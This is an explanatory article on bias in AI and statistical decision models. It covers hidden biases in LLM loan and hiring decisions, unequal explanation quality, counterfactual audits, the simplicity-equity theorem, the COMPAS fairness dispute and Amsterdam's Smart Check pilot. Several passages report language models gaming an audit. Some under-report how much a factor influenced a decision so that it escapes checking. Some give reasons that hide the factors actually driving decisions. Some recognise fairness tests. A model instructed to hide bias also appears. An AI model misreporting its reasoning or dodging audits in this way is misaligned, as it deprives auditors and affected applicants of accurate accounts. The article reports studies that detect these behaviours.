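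Evidence from inside the models supports the view that race and sex affected the decisions. Karvonen and Marks found patterns corresponding to these characteristics in the internal numbers of four open-weight models and shifted them to a neutral midpoint. This usually reduced the gaps to below one percentage point. It also reduced a gap between candidates from historically Black colleges and those from mostly white colleges, even though their résumés didn't state their race.

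*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search, so that auditors don't have to guess every bias in advance. A language model reads a sample of applications and lists factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the program writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and records which decisions change. It reports a hidden bias if significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other and the model being tested cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases.

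The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using 1,336 to 2,500 applications for each task. The hidden biases they found changed acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities. Some models also favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or seemed fluent in English.

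Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Someone who read either answer alone would probably find it reasonable. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed.

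Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Mentioning it more often does not make Grok fairer. The program counts a factor as mentioned even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. A model could therefore say that ethnicity doesn't matter, be influenced by it anyway and still pass this test.

When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased and to hide it, the program caught 85% of the biases. It can also miss factors that the first language model never suggests. A reasoning model and a similar ordinary model failed to mention biases at nearly the same rate, which casts doubt on the hope that longer reasoning makes models disclose more. Publishing the reasoning text that many AI companies withhold would therefore not reliably reveal this kind of bias.

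### Explanations that work better for some groups

Even an honest company can mislead people if its explanation method fits the model better for one group than another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared this fit, called fidelity, between groups on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The largest gap came from using LIME to explain a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. In the intensive care data, the equivalent gap was only 0.8 points.

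The group that gets the worst explanations can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the lower figure was only 6.9 points below the average. The average is closer to the larger group's figure, which implies that men, who make up about two-thirds of the records, got the worse explanations.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that such differences can distort how fair a model looks. The gap in approval rates under the explanation differs from the real gap by the difference between the two groups' average errors. In the earlier example, the rule list's errors raised women's approval rate by 7.2 points and left men's unchanged, so the 13-point gap shrank by 7.2 points. A simplified model can therefore hide bias by accident in the same way that fairwashing does on purpose, or make a fair model look biased.

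*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a model that bases its diagnoses partly on irrelevant details, such as the name of the hospital. If the explanations show this for male patients but wrongly point to fever and heart rate for female patients, doctors will learn to distrust the model only when they treat men. Women would then get more wrong diagnoses, even if the model were equally bad for everyone.

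The two teams disagree about SHAP. Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap when SHAP used all the inputs, because its scores always add up to the model's output, but they did find gaps when they limited it to fewer inputs. Dai and colleagues found SHAP more prone to gaps than most of the methods they tested. They altered the inputs that the explanation ranked as unimportant and checked whether the prediction stayed the same, which is closer to how people use a short list of reasons.

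When the model being explained was a neural network, extra training on the cases that LIME's simple model got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one or two points often remained. Giving each group equal weight in the training data did not reliably help a decision tree that imitated the whole model. Counterfactuals can also be unequal, for instance if women typically have to change more than men to win approval. *Analyzing the Interplay Between Privacy, Explainability, and Fairness in Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ezzeddine, 2026) develops a method for generating counterfactuals that are fairer in this sense.

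### What people do with the explanations

Even an accurate explanation helps only if it changes what someone does. In a randomised experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The increase was 4.4 points when they also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

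The researchers also showed participants predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which overestimated the chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions reduced participants' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, which could have alerted participants to the bias, but the 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible.

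People seem to notice bias more easily when an explanation names the protected characteristic. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped participants recognise the direct bias but not the proxy bias. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. Telling participants that the model was biased, and that the proxy was linked to the protected characteristic, helped with the proxy bias.

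Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) found something similar when people guessed others' occupations from short biographies with AI advice. Participants overruled more of the stereotypical recommendations when the explanation highlighted words plainly about gender, and accepted more of them, including the wrong ones, when it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job. Dai and colleagues also cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that misrepresented the role of race could persuade experts to trust a biased model.

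Biased advice can sway people even without an explanation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. When the system favoured one racial group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. When the system was neutral or absent, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. A lender should therefore not count on its loan officers to correct a biased model just because they can see explanations of its decisions.

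### Testing decisions instead of reading reasons

The most direct test for bias is to change one detail and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a lender runs 1,000 applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In 40 cases the model approves only the man, and in 15 it approves only the woman. If sex had no effect, the 55 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in a thousand tests. The test shows a bias of 2.5 percentage points in favor of men, and the lender doesn't need explanations of the model's decisions to run it.

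The size of a feature attribution is a poor guide to whether bias changed a decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compared attribution size with counterfactual tests, which change the protected details and their proxies. Large attributions did not pick out the decisions that bias had changed, so the paper's method uses counterfactual tests instead.

An auditor's choice of which factors to test can also encourage a model to hide bias. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an auditor who asks a model how much each factor influenced its answer, then checks mainly the factors it reports as important. Suppose changing the name reverses the decision half the time, and the auditor tries three changes. The measured influence can be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1, but never a half, so even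 an honest report loses points for inaccuracy. Reporting no influence avoids the check and loses no points. When the researchers spelled out these rewards, five commercial language models almost always under-reported, but they answered honestly once the checks no longer depended on the report. Models may not behave this way in ordinary use, but auditors can remove the incentive by checking some factors at random.

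Tests that change only a name have found less bias in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that gender and other demographic cues had no significant effect on hiring scores or rankings from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. But *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models across 177 occupations and found that they favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates.

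Test design may explain part of this disagreement. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications with different names, the models ranked them all equally and usually identified the request as a fairness test. They also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the equal rankings were not a measure of racial bias. The researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality. Even then, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. GPT-6 Luna's answers varied so much between identical runs that the variation could have hidden a real bias. Auditors can check for such problems by repeating each request, shuffling the order of candidates and planting a known bias to see whether the test detects it.

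Changing only a name also misses proxies such as postcodes, which is why Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood instead. To find proxies nobody has thought of, the lender has to compare approvals and errors between groups of real applicants, which requires knowing each applicant's group. A difference in approval rates does not prove discrimination by itself, because it might reflect real differences in income or debt. The lender can then use explanations to look for inputs that might be causing the difference, and change them to see whether the decisions change.

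## Are simpler, easier-to-explain models less fair?

A simpler model can be less fair than a complex one because it may leave out information that would show the strengths of people from a disadvantaged group. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that, under certain assumptions, every simple model has a more complex alternative that is more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. Experiments on real data give less clear results. Interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex ones, and models with almost the same accuracy can treat groups very differently.

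### What a simple model leaves out

Suppose a college has 1,000 applicants with good grades, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Some also have a second strength, such as an excellent essay. Applicants with the second strength succeed on the course 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, whichever group they belong to. In group A 80% have it, but in group B only 20% do, perhaps because their schools taught less writing. (The figures are invented.)

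A simple model that looks only at grades gives everyone a score of 70%, because half of all applicants have the second strength. The 100 strong members of group B also get 70%, although their chance of success is 90%, and they have no way to show it.

The simple model also gives the college a reason to look at group membership. The average success rate is 82% in group A and 58% in group B, so a college that cares only about success can improve its results by preferring group A. It would then score a strong applicant from group B at 58% and a weaker applicant from group A at 82%, even though the weaker applicant has only a 50% chance of success. If the college had read the essays, group membership would not have helped it predict success any better.

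The table shows what happens if the college has 500 places and chooses at random between applicants with the same score.

| How the college ranks applicants | Places for group B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 250 | 350 |
| Grades and group | 0 | 410 |
| Grades and second strength | 100 | 450 |
| Strong members of group B first, then everyone else at random | 278 | 361 |

Putting the strong members of group B first produces more successes than the grades-only model and gives group B more places. Using the second strength for everyone produces the most successes but gives group B fewer places than the grades-only model does. So the more equitable alternative that the theorem guarantees is not always the most accurate model.

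### The theorem and its assumptions

Kleinberg and Mullainathan treat a model as dividing people into cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the average true value of the people in it, and the institution admits people from the highest-scoring cell downwards. A full model has a separate cell for each combination of features. Simplifying it merges cells, and a simplification is non-trivial if it puts people with different true values in the same cell. Dropping an input or using a short decision tree usually does this.

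Write *f(x)* for the true value of an applicant with features *x*, and μ(*x*, A) for the share of all applicants who have those features and belong to group A. The theorem assumes that group membership makes no difference to true value once the features are known. It also assumes that group B is disadvantaged in a strong sense: whenever *f(x)* > *f(x′)*,

μ(*x*, A) / μ(*x*, B) > μ(*x′*, A) / μ(*x′*, B).

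Group A's share rises with each step up in value. In the college example, the ratio of group A to the other group is 4 among applicants with the second strength and ¼ among the rest. Finally, every combination of features must occur in both groups, and different sets of applicants must not have the same average value by coincidence.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency by the average true value of the people admitted, and equity by the share of them from the disadvantaged group. One model strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of admissions, and better on both for at least one. They prove that every simple model can be strictly improved, including every non-trivial simplification that ignores group membership.

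The proof is short for models that ignore group membership. A merged cell contains people of different values from both groups. The members of group B with the most valuable features in that cell have a true value above the cell's average, so if the institution gives some of them a cell of their own, they move up the ranking. The people it admits first then have a higher average value, and more of them come from group B. With 100 places, the college would admit all 100 strong members of group B and expect 90 successes, compared with 50 members of group B and 70 successes under grades alone.

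This step would work for group A too, because moving its strongest members up would raise both accuracy and group A's share. The disadvantage assumption matters for simple models that already sort people by group. It also matters for the paper's other main result. If a model ignores group membership and merges people of different values, adding group membership always makes it more accurate and reduces the disadvantaged group's share of places.

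Group membership can even predict who is qualified better than a real qualification does. Suppose an employer wants people with at least two of three independent strengths, each of which occurs in 90% of group A and 10% of an equally large group B. The employer will hire half the applicants but can check only one thing about them. If it hires everyone with a particular strength, 91% of its recruits will be qualified, compared with 97% if it hires everyone in group A.

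Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after such policies took effect. Employers may have used race as a stand-in for the missing information.

A lower average in one group is not enough for the theorem to apply, so a lender can't assume it applies just because one group of applicants defaults more often. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a case in which group B has a slightly lower average value than group A, 17.4% against 18.2%, but a higher average both among people who have a certain strength and among people who lack it. Adding group membership to a model that uses this strength would therefore help group B.

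### How much accuracy an interpretable model loses

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of debts, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a complex model and explain it, but an interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize.

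Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret risk score in the *Loomis* case. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, most people's forms will contain at least one error. The list has fewer inputs to mistype, and anyone who thinks it unfair to count being male against someone can see the rule and object.

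*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) tested the claim about accuracy on several types of reoffending. The paper measured how often a model ranked someone who reoffended above someone who did not. On about 250,000 records from Kentucky, the best interpretable models scored within 1 percentage point of the best complex ones for two-year predictions. On the much smaller Broward dataset, the gap was at most 1.7 points.

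However, the best interpretable models in that study were not the simplest. One of them, EBM, adds up a separate curve for each input and can use many inputs. A much simpler model for Kentucky gave one point each for having at least two, three and five prior arrests. Its score was lower than EBM's by 3.7 points for Black people, 4.3 points for white people and 7.6 points for everyone else. That last group made up only 2.5% of the sample, so its figures are less certain, but the simpler model seems to have served it worst.

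Later work makes it harder to recommend one interpretable method for every task. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two classes, such as repay or default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which would do best. Methods that searched for very small models also took much longer to train. A lender that finds one decision tree inaccurate has therefore learned little about whether a good interpretable model exists.

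### Equally accurate models that differ in fairness

Rudin expects, on theoretical grounds, that a good interpretable model often exists. Many different models usually fit a limited set of records almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. These models can make different mistakes about different people, so some may be much fairer than others.

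*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much fairness can vary among scoring systems, which add up points for a person's characteristics and compare the total with a threshold. For each model size, it finds the largest possible gaps between groups in either direction while keeping accuracy close to the best achievable.

On Taiwanese credit card records, models that used up to 15 characteristics and met the strictest accuracy limit ranged from predicting default 16 percentage points more often for women to predicting it 6 points more often for men. Choosing arbitrarily among models that perform about equally well could therefore produce a large bias that better accuracy does not justify. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that developers need to look deliberately for the fairer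 models.

Making the scoring systems smaller left less choice between models. With at most nine characteristics, no model met the strictest accuracy limit. Under a looser limit, the disadvantage to women ranged from 0.9 to 12.4 points, and Langlade and colleagues conclude that some disadvantage was inevitable. But these figures are averages over five random samples of 500 people, and the results varied so much that at least one sample must have allowed a model with no disadvantage to women.

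The result also depended on the type of model and the measure of fairness. For small flowcharts whose branches can rejoin, cutting the number of questions from seven to four hardly narrowed the range, although each question could combine many inputs and so be hard to understand. On US census records, scoring systems with fewer than 20 characteristics always predicted high incomes less often for women than for men. Among people who actually had high incomes, though, even small systems could favour women. Since a model generally can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, a lender has to choose a measure before it can say how much fairness it loses by using a simpler model.

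Ferry and colleagues describe another experiment that varied the number of inputs a model could use. The effect on fairness depended largely on how the sensitive characteristic, the other inputs and the outcome were related in each dataset. When the sensitive characteristic was correlated with the outcome, using it directly made the model much less fair, so a model with fewer inputs could be fairer if it left that characteristic out.

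A small model at least makes some biases easy to find. One of Langlade and colleagues' scoring systems for credit cards predicts default when someone has more than 10 points. It gives 5 points for a late payment in each of two particular months and 2 points for being female. If a man and a woman both paid late in those two months, he has 10 points and she has 12, so the model predicts that only she will default. A lender could see this penalty in the table of points without running any tests, although a proxy for sex would be harder to spot.

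### When a fairness correction makes a model harder to read

Developers can make a model fairer by changing the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* warns that many of these corrections don't work well with interpretable models.

Changing the data often means replacing the original inputs with mixtures of them that reveal less about a protected characteristic. Suppose a lender turns income, debt and postcode into three new numbers, each calculated from all three inputs. A rule list built on these numbers might have only two lines, but telling an applicant that their second number was too low would not explain the decision to them.

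Changing a model's decisions afterwards keeps its inputs readable but adds a step that isn't in the model's rules. If a lender reverses some refusals to narrow the gap between two groups, one applicant may get a loan despite meeting every published condition for refusal, while another with the same record is refused. The lender could instead set a different pass mark for each group, which is easy to understand but openly uses the protected characteristic.

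Building fairness into the training is more promising, because the result can still be a short rule list. This is computationally hard because the program has to search a vast number of possible lists for one that is accurate, short and fair. Ferry and colleagues report that newer methods speed up the search by using the conflict between accuracy and fairness to rule out many lists early.

Another compromise is a hybrid model, which uses readable rules for some people and a complex model for the rest. One such model for the Florida records predicts that people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend. It has two other similar rules and uses a large collection of decision trees for everyone else. If members of one group fit the rules less often, a smaller share of them get a decision based on rules they can read.

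In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in thousands of hybrid models. In some, nearly everyone in one group got a readable decision while almost no one in another did. With one training method, Black defendants in Florida were generally less likely than others to get a readable decision. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people.

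The researchers could reduce this problem while barely changing accuracy or the number of rules. When they allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points during training, the gaps on new data shrank, and the decisions themselves often became fairer too. But for many people, getting a readable decision was still arbitrary, because equally accurate models gave readable decisions to different people.

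### What the theorem means for a real choice

The theorem undermines the idea that an institution gives up accuracy in exchange for fairness when it simplifies a model, but it doesn't show that a given complex model is fairer than a given simple one. In the college example, using the second strength cut group B's places from 250 to 100. To keep 250 places for group B, the college could use the essays to choose the strongest people within each group and expect 390 successes instead of 350. But that means treating the groups differently, which the law may forbid. Many of the improvements in the proof also depend on group membership, and some require the institution to treat identical applicants differently at random.

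A more complex model can still be easy to understand. The college could explain in one sentence a model that used both grades and essays. The theorem proves only that some improvement exists, and the improvement may be too small to justify a model that nobody can follow.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that the scores reflect each applicant's true value. A real lender must estimate that value from past records, and a very detailed model may have only a few records for each kind of applicant. It may then fit chance patterns or reproduce the prejudice of past loan officers in more detail. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also leave open whether their result holds for models that approximate true value with a weighted sum, as many credit scores do.

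Rudin proposes banning complex models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A lender could apply a stricter test by training several models of each kind and comparing their accuracy and their treatment of different groups on new applicants. If a complex model does clearly better for a disadvantaged group, the lender can look for the input responsible, such as a record of paying rent on time, and try adding it to the interpretable model.

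## Why can bias not be removed completely?

Developers cannot remove all bias from a model. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, a change that satisfies one reasonable definition of fairness violates another. Models also learn from records of how police, lenders and welfare offices treated people in the past, and fairness tests that rely on the same records cannot detect the errors in them.

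### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known example began in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organization ProPublica into COMPAS, the secret risk score in the *Loomis* case. Journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. COMPAS made errors at about the same rate for Black and white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants to have been labeled low-risk.

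Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for Black and white defendants, because about the same share of those labeled high-risk in each group were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, finding that each score corresponded to about the same chance of arrest regardless of race.

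Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. At any cut-off of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups, but the error rates differed.

Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Differences in criminal record explain only part of this gap. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

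*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had raised the share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes how reliable the labels look but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not explain the dispute.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that four quantities are tied together:

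FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, so 1 − FNR is the share it detects.

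Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B (the figures are invented). In group A, 500 people will be arrested again, and in group B, 200 will. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the people who will be arrested again, and its precision is 70%, meaning that 70% of the people it flags will be arrested again.

In group A the tool flags 500 people. With 70% precision, 350 of those flags are correct and 150 are wrong. The 150 wrongly flagged people are among the group's 500 people who will have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 30%. In group B the tool flags 200 people with the same precision, 140 correctly and 60 wrongly. The 60 are among the group's 800 people who will have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is only 7.5%.

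A person in group A who will not be arrested again is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. Group A has more people who will be arrested again, so the same precision produces more wrong flags, and these are spread over fewer people who will not be. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

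The table shows what happens if someone insists on equal false positive rates.

| Change to the tool | False positive rate, A and B | Share detected, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% and 7.5% | 70% and 70% | 70% and 70% |
| Ignore three-quarters of A's flags at random | 7.5% and 7.5% | 17.5% and 70% | 70% and 70% |
| Wrongly flag 180 more people in B | 30% and 30% | 70% and 70% | 70% and 37% |
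| Make the tool more accurate for A only | 7.5% and 7.5% | 70% and 70% | 90% and 70% |

Ignoring flags at random means missing about 260 more people in group A who will have a new arrest, and their victims may well belong to group A too. Wrongly flagging more people in group B helps nobody. A more accurate tool for group A would be welcome if someone could build it, but a flag would then mean a 90% chance of arrest in group A and 70% in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged members of group A more harshly.

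For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. She thought it might sometimes be better to let precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, notes that US anti-discrimination law would generally forbid this.

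Statistical parity (flagging equal shares of both groups) would not settle the matter either. A tool that never made a mistake would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, the same numbers as this tool.

### A proof that covers every method

Chouldechova's equation applies to tools that either flag someone or don't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. Their result involves three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The second requires the two groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome, and the third requires the same among people without it. These last two are called balance conditions.

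They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof takes a few lines with the numbers above. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people with the outcome, which is 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Call the average score *x* for people without the outcome and *y* for people with it. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so

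500*x* + 500*y* = 500 and 800*x* + 200*y* = 200.

These simplify to *x* + *y* = 1 and 4*x* + *y* = 1, and the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Everyone without the outcome must score 0 and everyone with it must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, both groups would give the same equation and many solutions would work. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would be the simplest, and it would meet all three fairness conditions, but it wouldn't help a judge distinguish one person from another.

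The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge or a caseworker who estimates risks without a computer. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) found a similar conflict in sharing out resources so that every group benefits equally, because reasonable ways of measuring benefit contradict one another.

### Errors that tuning can't see

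The theorem takes the outcomes as given, but recorded outcomes are often only proxies for the real ones. COMPAS is meant to predict crime, while the records show arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A model trained on these records will rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Its scores will still pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrest records.

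Other outcomes are never recorded. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. If past loan officers turned down nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, the lender can't tell which refusals were mistakes. Adjusting the model won't supply the missing repayment data. The lender would have to lend to some of those people and see whether they repaid.

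Even accurate records can reflect earlier unfairness. Green argues that much of the difference in reoffending between Black and white defendants in the US is real and results from unequal treatment, including unequal access to schooling and housing. In Green's view, measurement errors explain only part of the difference, and it does not come from chance or from anything inherent in the groups. If so, even a perfectly accurate model would pass those disadvantages on.

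In an April 2026 interview for *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, published by Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, researcher Hilde Weerts said that people can establish discrimination only once it has occurred. Amsterdam's welfare office ran into this problem after years of preparation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Pulitzer Center's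 *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

The city chose an interpretable model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM). The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

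A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but opposed the project as a whole. In March 2022 the council wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality.

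| Measure | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated foreign applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The figures imply base rates of about 60% and 47%, so some conflict of this kind was unavoidable according to Chouldechova's equation.

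The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of the whole group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too concerned with the model's efficiency. When the city tried the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested caseworkers, who had the opposite tendency and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

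To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and faulty applications. The gap in wrong flags between the nationality groups almost disappeared, while the gap in precision grew. The model already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and the change widened that gap, which the city had not tested for.

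In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones. It sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved to be investigated.

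The extra investigations probably happened because the model's cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men, for example, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. But the city couldn't rule out discrimination, and to find out, it would have had to keep testing the model on people who needed the money.

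Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam then returned to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city was also choosing a biased process. That is a fair criticism of the outcome, but not a strong argument for keeping Smart Check, which had not outperformed the caseworkers at the job the city built it for.

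No one can fully check the published figures either. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. It also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

One response to the impossibility theorems is to argue that not all of the conditions matter. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 75% and 8 have coins labelled 12.5%. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 60% and 10 have coins labelled 40%. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads, so the base rates are equal.

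One method is to read each coin's label and predict heads if the chance of heads is above 50%. No method could predict better, and the prediction does not depend on the room. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B, and precision is 75% in room A and 60% in room B. These measures differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Since the method is fair even though the measures differ, Hedden concludes that fairness does not require them to be equal. Of the 11 fairness criteria in the paper, calibration within groups is the only one this argument does not rule out.

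This is a good reason not to treat every gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but it is a weaker defence of COMPAS or Smart Check. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness, and that rooms, unlike race or sex, have no history of oppression and no influence on the coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck and three colleagues, which argues that some predictions differ morally from others and so need different fairness criteria. The coins' labels are also correct by definition, whereas a welfare office can base its predictions only on past investigations.

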